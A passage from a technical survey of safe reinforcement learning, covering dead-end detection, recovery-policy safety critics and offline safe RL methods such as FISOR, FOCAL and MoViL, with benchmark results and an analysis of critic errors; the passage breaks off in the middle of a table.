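### What hospital records cannot show

A state is a dead end only if no possible treatment would lead to recovery, but hospital records contain only the treatments that doctors gave. If every similar patient received high doses and died, there is no way to tell from the data whether a low dose would have saved them. The network still produces an estimate for the low dose by extrapolating from other patients. Some treatments may therefore look better than they are because few such patients received them, and choosing treatments with high estimates tends to select these overestimates.

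The records also make it hard to tell whether a treatment caused harm. Doctors give the strongest treatment to the patients they are most worried about. If their worry comes from something outside the 44 measurements, the network will attribute the extra deaths to the treatment. The similar scores before the first flag make this less likely, but they cover only what the hospital measured.

Deaths in the data also partly reflect decisions to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues count the last recorded point of a non-survivor's stay as the time of death, though the patient may have died hours or days later. This includes cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to end treatment. If doctors stop treating patients who seem beyond help, the network will learn that these patients die, whether or not further treatment could have saved some of them.

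A red flag is also much weaker evidence than the mathematical definition requires, because the threshold of −0.25 corresponds to an estimated 25 per cent risk of death and a dead end has a risk of 100 per cent. The paper nevertheless describes the 2.7 per cent of non-survivors flagged 48 hours before the end as having entered unavoidable dead ends. Elsewhere it warns against treating a red flag as a mathematical dead end, and says that nobody should use the system to deny a patient treatment. The researchers had not tested the system on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review its advice. They trained the networks with an ordinary algorithm instead of one designed for recorded data, although they note that switching would be easy.

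In 2023, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi developed a version of Dead-end Discovery that is risk-sensitive, meaning that it gives more weight to the worst possible outcomes than an ordinary average does. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can therefore identify dead ends earlier.

### A critic that evaluates the recovery policy

Zhang and colleagues brought dead ends into the two-policy set-up of Recovery RL. They compare a learning agent to a beginner who has driven off several narrow roads and concludes that such roads are dangerous. That is true when the beginner drives alone, but with an expert in the car who can take the wheel in time, the beginner can practise there safely. The critic should therefore estimate what would happen if the expert took over after the proposed action.

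Their method, DEA-RRL, trains its safety critic to evaluate the recovery policy alone. Each improves the other during pretraining, since the recovery policy learns to minimise the critic's estimate and the critic re-estimates the risk of the improved policy. In a world without chance, the result should approach

Q\*(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · min Q\*(s′, a′)

where the minimum is over all actions a′. Here c is 1 if the step from s to s′ causes a failure. Q\* is therefore the risk that remains if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. This is close to the safety value in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which also depends on the safest available actions.

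By the first theorem, the critic Q\* never restricts exploration more than another policy's critic would. Q\* is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, so any action that passes the threshold under another policy's critic also passes under Q\*.

The second theorem says that the right threshold keeps the agent out of dead ends entirely. It assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that each action in a given state always has the same result, and that every dead end leads to failure within at most H steps. The proof has three steps:

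1. From a safe state, the agent can stay safe forever, so the lowest achievable risk is 0. From a dead end, the failure comes after at most H steps. The cost falls on the step that causes it, after at most H − 1 discounts, so the risk is at least γ_risk^(H−1).
2. An action that leads into a dead end adds one more discount, so its risk is at least γ_risk^H. An action that causes a failure directly has a risk of 1.
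3. With the threshold set at γ_risk^H, every action below it leads to a safe state. An agent that starts in a safe state and finds such an action at each step never enters a dead end.

The threshold depends heavily on the discount. Suppose the car's top speed is 20 metres per second and it makes ten decisions per second. If it starts braking from that speed slightly too late, it takes almost 2.5 seconds to hit the obstacle, so H is 25. The threshold is then 0.78 with a discount of 0.99, but 0.004 with a discount of 0.8, which a neural network would have trouble distinguishing from 0.

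The proof fails when transitions are random. With γ_risk = 0.8 and H = 5, the threshold is 0.33. If an action leads to a dead end half the time and to a safe state otherwise, and the dead end takes the full five steps to end in failure, the action's risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.16. This is below the threshold, so the agent may take the action even though it leads to certain failure half the time. Dead-end Discovery, which does not discount, would give the same action a value of −0.5. Zhang and colleagues allow for randomness and for errors in the critic by choosing a small threshold, which gives up some of the extra freedom to explore.

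### What the critic in Recovery RL evaluates

Zhang and colleagues write that the critic in Recovery RL evaluates the task policy alone. In the original paper, however, Thananjeyan and colleagues use the critic to evaluate the composite policy, which combines the task and recovery policies, and train it on that policy's experience. Its risk estimate therefore already accounts for the recovery policy taking over. An earlier version of the paper describes the estimate as the risk of the policy currently acting in the environment.

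The first theorem still holds after this correction, because Q\* is also the lower bound for the composite policy, but the advantage may be much smaller. Suppose the environment and the task policy are deterministic and the critic is exact. If an action's risk is above the threshold, the risk in the next state is even higher, because the violation is one step closer. The task policy is in control only when its action's risk is below the threshold, so the recovery policy must be in control in that state and, by the same reasoning, at every later step until the violation. An action is therefore in the zone only if the recovery policy would fail after it, which is also what the critic in DEA-RRL tests.

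The criticism therefore applies mainly to early learning. During pretraining the task policy is still untrained, so a critic that accounts for its behaviour may rate many safe actions as dangerous. The agent then seldom tries those actions, so an oversized recovery zone shrinks slowly.

### DEA-RRL in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested DEA-RRL on five navigation tasks in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The robot was a simple point in three tasks, a car in CarGoal1 and a four-legged robot in DoggoGoal1. Any violation ended the episode. The offline data came from two million transitions, half from the training of an ordinary agent and half from random actions, which added variety because the ordinary agent's failures tended to be similar. The researchers kept only the 100 transitions before each violation.

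DEA-RRL froze the critic and the recovery policy before the task policy started learning, so that the task policy had a stable environment. The table compares DEA-RRL with three other methods. SAC (soft actor-critic) ignores safety. WCSAC is a Lagrangian method that limits the cost of the worst outcomes. The Recovery RL variant differs slightly from the original algorithm because its critic evaluates the task policy. Each cell gives the average reward, the violation rate in 500 test episodes and the number of violations during training.

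| Task | SAC | WCSAC | Recovery RL variant | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8; 4.3%; 1,642 | 2.9; 0.8%; 1,453 | 2.8; 3.8%; 311 | 2.9; 2.3%; 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4; 51.9%; 3,330 | 19.0; 6.9%; 1,451 | 7.5; 0%; 92 | 20.8; 1.8%; 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6; 75.3%; 12,375 | 7.8; 5.5%; 5,739 | 1.2; 7.8%; 408 | 14.1; 3.5%; 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7; 73.0%; 14,850 | 18.7; 3.5%; 6,199 | 1.8; 4.3%; 1,006 | 15.4; 9.1%; 786 |
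| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0; 90.8%; 31,450 | 1.1; 1.3%; 10,825 | 7.0; 22.0%; 546 | 7.0; 4.8%; 706 |

In DynamicEnv and PointGoal1, DEA-RRL earned the highest reward and had the fewest violations during training. Results were mixed for the two more complex robots. In CarGoal1, WCSAC reached a higher reward and had fewer test violations than DEA-RRL, but it had about eight times as many violations during training. In DoggoGoal1, DEA-RRL earned no more reward than the Recovery RL variant and had more training violations, though its final policy was safer. The training counts exclude violations in the offline data, some of which came from training an ordinary agent.

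The change of critic explains only part of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues made the Recovery RL variant's critic evaluate the recovery policy, the variant became much less cautious, but its recovery policy still took over often and it earned little reward. They attribute this to poor risk estimates for actions missing from the recordings. DEA-RRL trains its critic with an offline reinforcement learning technique that avoids estimating the risk of such actions. Its recovery policy can still choose them, because an unknown action is better than one that is certain to fail. A version whose recovery policy could choose only recorded actions was unsafe.

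Because DEA-RRL's critic and recovery policy do not depend on the task policy, they can also be added to a policy that has finished training. In PointGoal1, adding them to the trained SAC policy cut its test violation rate from 75 per cent to zero and its reward from 12.6 to 10.6. The recovery policy was in control for 28 per cent of steps, compared with 55 per cent for the Recovery RL variant. In DoggoGoal1 the violation rate fell from 91 to 0.2 per cent, but the recovery policy was in control for 78 per cent of steps, which suggests that the learned zone contained many actions that do not lead to dead ends. The reward was still 13.3, almost twice what the task policy earned when it trained with takeovers from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower reward from training with takeovers to the agent needing longer training, because takeovers make this environment harder to explore.

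## Learning a safe policy from recorded data alone

DEA-RRL learns its safety critic and recovery policy from recorded data, but its task policy still learns by acting in the environment and causes violations there. Safe offline reinforcement learning trains the whole policy from recorded data. The agent gets a fixed set of transitions (s, a, r, c, s′), usually including violations, and must finish learning its policy before it takes its first action. This suits industrial plants and road vehicles, where trial and error is dangerous and accurate simulators are often missing. Dead-end Discovery also learns from recorded data alone, but it only identifies treatments to avoid and does not produce a policy.

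### Errors that practice would have corrected

When a critic underestimates the risk of an action missing from the recordings, training pushes the policy towards that action. Suppose the recordings of a car behind a lorry contain only braking and gentle steering, and the critic estimates the risk of a sharp swerve as 0.05 when the true risk is 0.9. If the car could practise, it would swerve, crash and add a transition that raises the estimate. With only the recordings, the estimate stays at 0.05 and lowers the risk estimates for the states that lead to this one.

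Most methods therefore also keep the policy close to the behaviour policy π_β, the unknown mixture of people, scripts or earlier agents that produced the recordings:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d and D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε

D measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. The three aims conflict. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that stays close to recordings that include accidents may repeat them, while deleting those recordings often removes the behaviour that earned the most reward.

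### The standard recordings and how researchers score them

Most work in this field uses DSRL, a collection of datasets that *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced. Each dataset stores the observation, action, reward, cost and next observation for every step, and marks whether an episode ended by itself or ran out of time. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) describes the 38 tasks, which come from three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21. In some of these, a point or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles. In the others, one of five walking and swimming robots keeps to a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight running and circling tasks, and MetaDrive has nine driving tasks with different roads and traffic densities.

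Researchers report two scores:

normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = C / d

R and C are a policy's average total reward and cost per episode. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest total rewards in the dataset, so a policy's normalised reward can be below 0 or above 1. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. With d = 10, a normalised cost of 0.8 means an average cost of 8 per episode, or eight violating steps if each costs 1. A policy listed as safe in these tables can therefore still commit violations, and it may have a few very bad episodes even though its average cost is within the limit.

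The limit d differs between papers. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the LSPC method, uses the original protocol's limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. Several later papers use 10 or 5.

### Cost critics and penalties

A Lagrangian method raises its penalty λ when the policy's cost is above the limit. An agent that practises can count its violations to find that cost. Offline, the method has to estimate it from recordings of other policies, with the same errors on unrecorded actions. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid a separate cost estimate by choosing λ from a few fixed values. For each value, they replace the recorded reward with

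r − λ · (c − (1 − γ) · d)

and train an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. The term (1 − γ) · d spreads the limit over the steps, so a limit of 5 with γ = 0.99 allows a cost of 0.05 per step. Every ten updates, a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options to pick from the scores of earlier picks, selects a new λ. Two possible values were enough to stay within a limit of 5 on all six tasks in that test. Five values usually earned more reward.

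CPQ, from *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It first trains a variational autoencoder on the recorded state-action pairs to detect actions unlike those in the data, then pushes the estimated cost of those actions above the limit. The reward critic learns only from pairs whose estimated cost is within the limit, so a high reward estimate for an unfamiliar action should not spread to other states.

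Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, argue that these artificially high costs distort the critic and may make it generalise poorly. In their tests, CPQ's average reward on the MetaDrive tasks was −0.06, slightly below that of the worst recorded episode, and its cost on one Safety-Gymnasium task was 40 times the limit.

### Reweighting the recordings

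*COptiDICE* (2022) avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions by deciding how often the policy should repeat each recorded one. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, let ρ_D(s, a) be the same share in the recordings, and let w = ρ/ρ_D. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the optimisation behind the method, which chooses w to maximise

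E_D[w · r] − α · E_D[f(w)]

where E_D is the average over the recordings, f penalises weights that move the policy away from the recorded behaviour, and α sets the strength of that penalty. COptiDICE adds a limit on E_D[w · c], the cost of the reweighted behaviour.

The weights also have to describe behaviour that is physically possible. Without a further condition, the best solution would be to give all the weight to the moment of reaching the goal. The optimisation therefore requires, for every state,

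Σ_a w(s, a) · ρ_D(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · inflow(s)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and inflow(s) is the share of time the reweighted behaviour spends in steps leading to s. To spend more time at the goal, the policy must also spend more time in the states that lead to it. The final policy chooses actions in proportion to w · ρ_D, so an action missing from the data has probability zero.

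That is an attractive property, but these methods have been hard to train well. Zheng and colleagues attribute poor results to how the methods fit their equations. In their tests, COptiDICE averaged a reward of 0.55 on the Bullet tasks at 7.6 times the cost limit.

### Asking for a reward and a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from the last K steps of an episode. Each step includes the return-to-go and the cost-to-go, which are the total reward and cost collected over the rest of the episode. Training only reduces the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions. At deployment, the designer enters the desired totals, such as a reward of 60 and a cost of 5, and can change them without retraining.

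Some requested combinations of reward and cost are impossible. Suppose someone asks for a reward of 100 at a cost of 5, but the best recorded episode within that cost earned 60 at a cost of 3. The method adds a copy of that episode to the training data, with its return-to-go raised by 40 and its cost-to-go by 2. The network thus learns to respond to an impossible request by imitating the best safe episode in the data.

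Prediction alone tends to copy what is in the data. It may not combine the safe first half of one episode with the safe second half of another. Hu and colleagues therefore train reward and cost critics alongside the transformer and minimise

prediction error − α₁ · Q_r + α₂ · Q_c

At deployment, QPT generates several actions and executes the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. In the reported experiments, QPT consistently beat earlier methods across the 38 DSRL tasks. The cost critic must still judge generated actions, so the problem of unrecorded actions returns, though the prediction error keeps those actions near the data.

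### Feasibility-guided learning in full

Zheng and colleagues object to limits on expected cost because any positive limit allows some violations. A limit of zero would make nearly every state look unsafe, because an estimated total cost cannot be negative and a neural network almost never outputs exactly zero. Their method, FISOR, instead estimates the worst violation ahead, using a value that can be negative or positive.

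Let h(s) be negative in a safe state and positive in a violation. The feasibility value is

V_h(s) = min over policies of the largest h(s_t) from s onwards

This is the reachability value of Nakamura and colleagues with the sign reversed, so a positive V_h means danger. States with V_h ≤ 0 are feasible, meaning that some policy starting there avoids every violation. The others are dead ends, which Zheng and colleagues call infeasible states. In a feasible state, the policy should maximise reward without leaving the feasible region. In an infeasible state, it should ignore reward and minimise the coming violation.

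FISOR learns V_h and its action-based counterpart Q_h with two losses:

L(Q_h) = E[((1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V_h(s′)} − Q_h(s, a))²]

L(V_h) = E[|τ − 1(u > 0)| · u²], with u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)

The first is a Bellman error in which a maximum replaces the sum of costs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets h to −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation, following Zheng and colleagues. With the paper's discount of 0.99, a state from which a violation is certain k steps later has the value 26 · 0.99^k − 1, which stays positive up to 324 steps ahead. If h were 1 for a violation instead of 25, the limit would be 68 steps, so this number determines how early the method can recognise a dead end.

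The second loss approximates the minimum over actions using only the recorded ones. The true minimum would also cover unrecorded actions, and would select those whose danger is underestimated. With τ = 0.9, the loss weights errors on actions less dangerous than V_h nine times as heavily as errors on the rest, which pulls V_h towards the value of the safest recorded action.

The formula does not reach the minimum, so it can produce false alarms. Suppose every recorded action in a state is either completely safe, with Q_h = −1, or leads straight to a violation, with Q_h of about 24.7. If more than about 27 per cent of the actions lead to a violation, the formula gives a positive V_h and the state counts as infeasible, even though the recordings contain a safe action.

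A pair of reward critics uses the mirror image of this idea:

L(Q_r) = E[(r + γ · V_r(s′) − Q_r(s, a))²]

L(V_r) = E[|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²], with u = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s)

V_r therefore leans towards the most rewarding recorded actions. The policy then imitates the recordings, with a weight for each action:

w(s, a) = exp(α₁ · (Q_r − V_r)) if V_h ≤ 0 and Q_h ≤ 0

w(s, a) = 0 if V_h ≤ 0 and Q_h > 0

w(s, a) = exp(−α₂ · (Q_h − V_h)) if V_h > 0

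An action that leaves the feasible region gets no weight, however much reward it earns. In a dead-end state, the actions that reduce the danger most get the most weight. One network thus learns both the task behaviour and the recovery behaviour, with the weighting rule depending on the state.

The network is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in several small steps. To train it, FISOR adds noise z to a recorded action a, giving a_t = α_t · a + σ_t · z, and has the network z_θ predict the noise:

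L(θ) = E[w(s, a) · ‖z − z_θ(a_t, s, t)‖²]

The schedules α_t and σ_t set the noise level at step t. Zheng and colleagues prove that multiplying the usual loss by w is enough to make the model sample from the weighted distribution. At deployment, the model generates 16 actions, and the agent executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

The critics train without the policy, so errors do not pass back and forth between them as in a Lagrangian method. When Zheng and colleagues set the dead-end weight to zero, the normalised cost rose from 0.26 to 4.61 on one button-pressing task and from 0.33 to 5.46 on a goal task. This suggests that the finished policies enter states that the critic rates as infeasible, and that what they learned to do there affects the cost. Replacing V_h with an ordinary cost estimate made the policy too cautious, and in the car-running task the reward fell from 0.73 to −0.33.

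### FOCAL and the trouble with exponential weights

The exponential in FISOR's weights magnifies the critics' errors. If the weight is exp(3 · A), where A is the estimated advantage of an action, overestimating A by 1 multiplies the action's weight by about 20. A few overestimated actions can dominate an update. Implementations cap the weights, but then all actions above the cap count equally.

Keswani and colleagues' system, FOCAL, follows the slope of the critic instead. Its policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses a recorded action into a latent code z and rebuilds an action â from z and the state. The loss depends on which region the recorded step belongs to:

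feasible: ‖a − â‖² − λ_r · Q_r(s, â)

infeasible: ‖a − â‖² + λ_h · Q_h(s, â)

Another term keeps the latent codes close to a standard normal distribution. Each recorded step contributes the gradient of only one critic, so no coefficient is needed to trade reward against safety within a step. FOCAL skips recorded actions that leave the feasible region and steps where V_h and Q_h are inconsistent. When Keswani and colleagues restored exponential weights, the cost on two tasks exceeded the limit at several points during training, whereas it stayed below the limit with FOCAL's own loss.

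At deployment, FOCAL samples 16 latent codes and decodes them into actions. The sampling range narrows as V_h approaches zero, so FOCAL tries more typical actions near danger. It executes the action with the highest Q_r among those with Q_h ≤ 0, or the one with the lowest Q_h if there are none. A thousand steps in a walking task took FOCAL 1.43 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR's diffusion model.

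Keswani and colleagues then compared the critic's ratings with what happened afterwards. In three tasks, the critic had rated the action as feasible in 12.5 to 25.7 per cent of the steps where a violation occurred immediately or later. Some of those violations may come from later mistakes by the policy, but Keswani and colleagues still conclude that FOCAL cannot guarantee safety in every state.

### Checking another policy's actions with Monotone Viability Learning

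FISOR and FOCAL build safety into the policy. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents MoViL, which handles safety separately from the policy, as Recovery RL does. MoViL learns which actions keep the agent in a safe region and uses this to check the actions that a separately trained policy proposes.

It starts from the set K₀ of all states that are not themselves violations, and shrinks it repeatedly:

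K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some action leads with certainty back into K_k

K_k contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for the next k steps. If a car will hit a wall on its third step whatever it does, its state is in K₂ but not in K₃. Under mild conditions, the sets converge on the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Every label is 0 or 1 at every stage, so distant dangers are not down-weighted as they would be with a discount.

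MoViL labels a recorded step 1 if it caused no violation and its next state was in the previous set. A network learns to predict this label from the state, and the state stays in the set if the estimated probability of a 1 is at least 0.1. The threshold is low because a wrongly excluded state never returns to the set, and states that lead only to it are then excluded too. MoViL also keeps any state that was followed by k safe steps in a recording.

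Wang and Zhang prove that, if the dynamics are deterministic and the network errors are small enough, the learned sets contain no state that is unsafe over the horizon considered. They also compared the sets with a precise numerical solution for a simulated car that drives around a circular obstacle at constant speed. MoViL wrongly excluded 0.62 per cent of the safe states and wrongly included 0.42 per cent of the unsafe ones. FISOR wrongly excluded 5.52 per cent of the safe states but included no unsafe ones. MoViL's set was more accurate overall, but a designer who cares only about excluding unsafe states would prefer FISOR's in this test.

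After the last round, two more networks learn to estimate whether taking a given action in a given state will stay in the safe set. The task policy imitates the 20% of episodes with the highest reward among those with a total cost of at most 10. At each step, MoViL takes the lower of the two networks' scores for the proposed action and executes the action if that score is at least 0.99. Otherwise, it compares the action with nine random variations of it and executes the one with the lowest estimated cost.

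This fallback is weaker than a trained recovery policy. It searches only near the original proposal, and its cost critic estimates future cost as if the agent will go on to behave as in the recordings, accidents included. Wang and Zhang still found the check useful. On the eight Bullet tasks, the imitating policy alone earned the most reward but came close to the cost limit. Always choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost earned much less reward and had a higher cost than the full method, so the full method's advantage seems to come from intervening only when the check fails.

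### When the recordings contain few or no violations

Like the safety critic in Recovery RL, a feasibility critic needs recorded violations. Without them, h(s) is −1 in every recorded state, and a critic that outputs −1 everywhere solves the Bellman equation exactly. Every state then counts as feasible, and FISOR's weights depend only on reward.

Recordings that end before an accident are common where accidents are expensive. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who stops a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision.

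Their system, PROCO, creates the missing violations in three steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and of the constraint in words, and writes a cost function as a result. The instructions ask it to be stricter than the constraint, so that states close to a violation also count as violations.
2. PROCO tests this function on up to 100 real violations, all of which it must recognise, and on the safe recordings, of which it may mark only a limited share as unsafe. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
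3. A group of networks learns to predict the next state. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates short runs with some random noise in the actions, and keeps those that end in a violation according to the new cost function. The feasibility critic trains on these runs as well as on the recordings, and assumes the worst of the group's predictions.

Step 1 needs to be strict because prediction errors add up with each simulated step. If the danger begins some distance before the wall, the simulation reaches it in fewer steps.

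Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the datasets of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, except for 100 per task that they used to test the cost functions. With a cost limit of 10, FISOR was then safe on none of the tasks, and its average cost was 10.7 times the limit. Adding PROCO made it safe on 15 tasks and reduced its average cost to 0.60 times the limit. PROCO also raised the number of safe tasks from 2 to 8 for LSPC, and from 1 to 12 for a method that switches between several trained policies.

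Adding PROCO cut FISOR's average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. On one car-driving task, FISOR with PROCO earned a reward of 0.13 with a cost of 0.02. In earlier tests by Zheng and colleagues, FISOR learned the same task from recordings that included violations and earned 0.49 with a cost of 0.83, which also counts as safe. Training on invented violations therefore seems to make the policy more cautious than training on real ones. When Xue and colleagues put a small number of real violations back into the recordings, FISOR with PROCO remained much safer than FISOR alone. With the full set, PROCO still lowered the cost but also reduced the reward.

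The standard benchmark hardly tests this situation. Keswani and colleagues found that episodes without violations make up less than 3 per cent of the datasets for three speed-limit tasks, so they trained FOCAL on the 20 per cent of episodes with the lowest cost. FOCAL stayed safe, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 for a hopping robot and from 0.81 to 0.46 for a four-legged one.

### The newest scores

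The table gives average normalised reward and cost from Keswani and colleagues' comparison on 26 DSRL tasks. The cost limit is 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. BCQ-Lag is a Lagrangian method, and plain imitation copies the behaviour in the whole dataset.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.49; 7.67 | 0.72; 10.58 | 0.40; 3.21 |
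| BCQ-Lag | 0.52; 12.58 | 0.71; 10.63 | 0.59; 7.48 |
| CPQ | 0.05; 11.51 | 0.32; 5.28 | −0.06; 0.24 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32; 6.96 | 0.55; 7.64 | 0.63; 10.26 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.61; 3.65 | 0.63; 2.09 | 0.25; 1.45 |
| LSPC | 0.49; 1.29 | 0.43; 0.32 | 0.59; 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.33; 0.39 | 0.39; 0.10 | 0.36; 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47; 0.39 | 0.54; 0.17 | 0.35; 0.70 |

Only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task. FOCAL earned clearly more reward on the first two groups, but on MetaDrive it earned about the same as FISOR with almost three times the safety cost. On the tasks both papers cover, the scores for FISOR and the older methods match those in Zheng and colleagues' 2024 table to two decimal places, so the comparison does not test those methods anew.

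MoViL was safe on all 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks with a cost limit of 10. Its average reward was 0.56 on Bullet and 0.58 on MetaDrive, at normalised costs of 0.04 and 0.03. Multiplying normalised costs by their limits allows a rough comparison with FOCAL. On MetaDrive, MoViL's average cost per episode was about 0.3, compared with about 3.5 for FOCAL, and MoViL earned much more reward. On Bullet the two methods were close. Wang and Zhang did not test MoViL on Safety-Gymnasium, which Zheng and colleagues consider the more difficult suite.

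Scores for the same method also vary between papers. Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR with a cost limit of 5 and measured a cost of 0.00 in a running task with a ball-shaped robot and 0.55 in the same task with a drone. These costs are divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is unsafe. Chemingui and colleagues ran FISOR's published code with the same limit and measured 1.28 and 2.52. Each figure averages only three training runs, and Chemingui and colleagues' runs with the ball-shaped robot had a standard deviation of 1.70, which is larger than the limit.

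## What happens when the recovery zone is drawn wrongly

Every takeover depends on a risk estimate from a neural network, and the network can get the boundary of the recovery zone wrong. If it rates a dangerous action as safe, the robot carries out the action and violates the constraint without a takeover. If it rates a safe action as dangerous, the recovery policy takes over unnecessarily, and enough false alarms on the way to the goal can keep the task policy from reaching it. The network can also flag a danger too late, so that the recovery policy takes over when the robot can no longer avoid a violation.

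Each of these errors can occur with the braking car. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop. If the critic never flags the approach, the car hits the obstacle at full speed. If the critic flags it at 22 metres, the car brakes but still hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Recovery RL would give both crashes a cost of 1, so the data would not show that the late takeover made the second one milder. Now suppose the goal is a parking space 10 metres from the obstacle, and the critic flags every approach within 60 metres, whatever the speed. The car then never crashes, but it can't reach the parking space either.

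### Violations with and without a takeover

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured what share of Recovery RL's violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. The two simplest navigation tasks had almost no violations to analyse.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
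| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot arm, camera images | 0% | not run |

In Object Extraction, nearly every violation came after the recovery policy took over. Thananjeyan and colleagues caution that these violations can result from late warnings as well as poor recoveries. The count would also include any violation that followed a false alarm, for example if the gripper backed away from a harmless position and knocked over another block.

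The researchers find the result encouraging because a robot without a good recovery policy could use the critic to decide when to call a human supervisor. That only works if the warning comes early enough for the person to act.

On the physical robot, every violation followed a danger that the critic missed, and Thananjeyan and colleagues identify the critic as the weak point. Its errors must have been large. With the risk discount of 0.55 used there, a move certain to cause a collision on the next step should score 0.55, but the critic must have scored the moves that caused the collisions at or below the threshold of 0.05. The arm's cables make its movements imprecise, so chance may partly explain some of the collisions. The result comes from three training runs.

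The low shares with the moving obstacle are harder to interpret, because the share depends on the recovery policy as well as the critic. Suppose the task policy proposes 100 actions that would end in a violation, and the critic flags 80 and lets the other 20 go ahead. If the recovery policy prevents a violation in 40 per cent of the flagged cases, 48 violations happen under its control, which is 71 per cent of the total. If it prevents a violation in 90 per cent of them, with the same critic, only 8 happen under its control, which is 29 per cent of the total.

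The drop from 55 to 27 per cent could therefore mean that the planner was better at rescuing the robot than the model-free policy, or that its critic missed more. The planner also had a higher ratio of successes to violations on this task, which fits the first explanation.

### Takeovers that add to the failures

Daneshmand and colleagues triggered takeovers with a hand-set safe region instead of a learned critic, so their experiments show the effects of an unreliable recovery controller more directly. They restarted each controller from states that a trained policy had driven the robot into. The controllers brought the robot back 97 to 100 per cent of the time for HalfCheetah and the Go1, but only 70 to 91 per cent for Ant. Even 91 per cent is poor when takeovers are frequent, because the chance of ten successes in a row is 39 per cent if each recovery succeeds independently of the others.

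Daneshmand and colleagues describe the result as a feedback cycle in which the robot keeps entering unsafe states, the recoveries keep failing, and the task policy never learns to avoid those states by itself. This would explain why, on Ant, the two versions of PPO that relied on the controller and relabelled its actions fell more often than PPO with no controller.

### Where the wrong estimates come from

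Violations are rare in the recordings. In Object Extraction, a critic that outputs zero everywhere would match the cost label of 98 per cent of the transitions. Training discourages this because the errors on the other 2 per cent are large, but an uncommon type of violation can still have little influence on the trained critic.

An average miss rate can hide a filter's failure on one kind of danger. In Mootz and colleagues' work, one filter used the world model's latent states and was set to accept about 2 per cent of all dangerous actions. It accepted 15 per cent of those that were dangerous only because of the block in the maze. The overall rate was still low because most dangers came from the walls. The higher rate for the block came from the encoder, which had dropped information about it, not from a shortage of examples.

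Lost information also causes false alarms. Mootz and colleagues sorted the recorded transitions into groups with similar latent states and similar actions. A filter that makes one decision per group and must reject every dangerous transition also has to reject every safe transition in the same group. With the world model's latent states, 96 to 97 per cent of safe transitions shared a group with a dangerous one, compared with 44 to 46 per cent for the separate safety encoder. These shares depend on how finely the data are grouped, and a trained classifier can make finer distinctions, but it cannot separate two situations that have the same latent state.

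The critic has to extrapolate for actions missing from the recordings, and its estimates can be too high or too low. Seo and colleagues varied the number of random trajectories in the training data and found that small datasets left large regions of the state space uncovered. When the failure classifier was also poor, the ordinary reachability filter became unreliable. Training a task policy makes this worse, because optimizing for reward pushes the policy toward high-reward actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe.

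A critic that evaluates an incompetent policy also overstates the danger. The critic that Srinivasan and colleagues trained was pessimistic early on. Its estimates may have been accurate for the policy at the time, but they were a poor guide to which actions are dangerous in themselves.

The risk discount determines how far this pessimism spreads. Take a robot in open space with a wall on one side. At each step an untrained policy moves it one step towards the wall or one step away, with equal probability. At distance x from the wall, the discounted risk of a collision is r^x, where

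r = (1 − √(1 − γ_risk²)) / γ_risk

A move towards the wall has a risk of γ_risk · r^(x−1), and a move away has a risk of γ_risk · r^(x+1). The table shows where a critic that evaluates this policy correctly would block each move at a threshold of 0.3.

| Risk discount | Blocks moves towards the wall | Blocks moves away from the wall |
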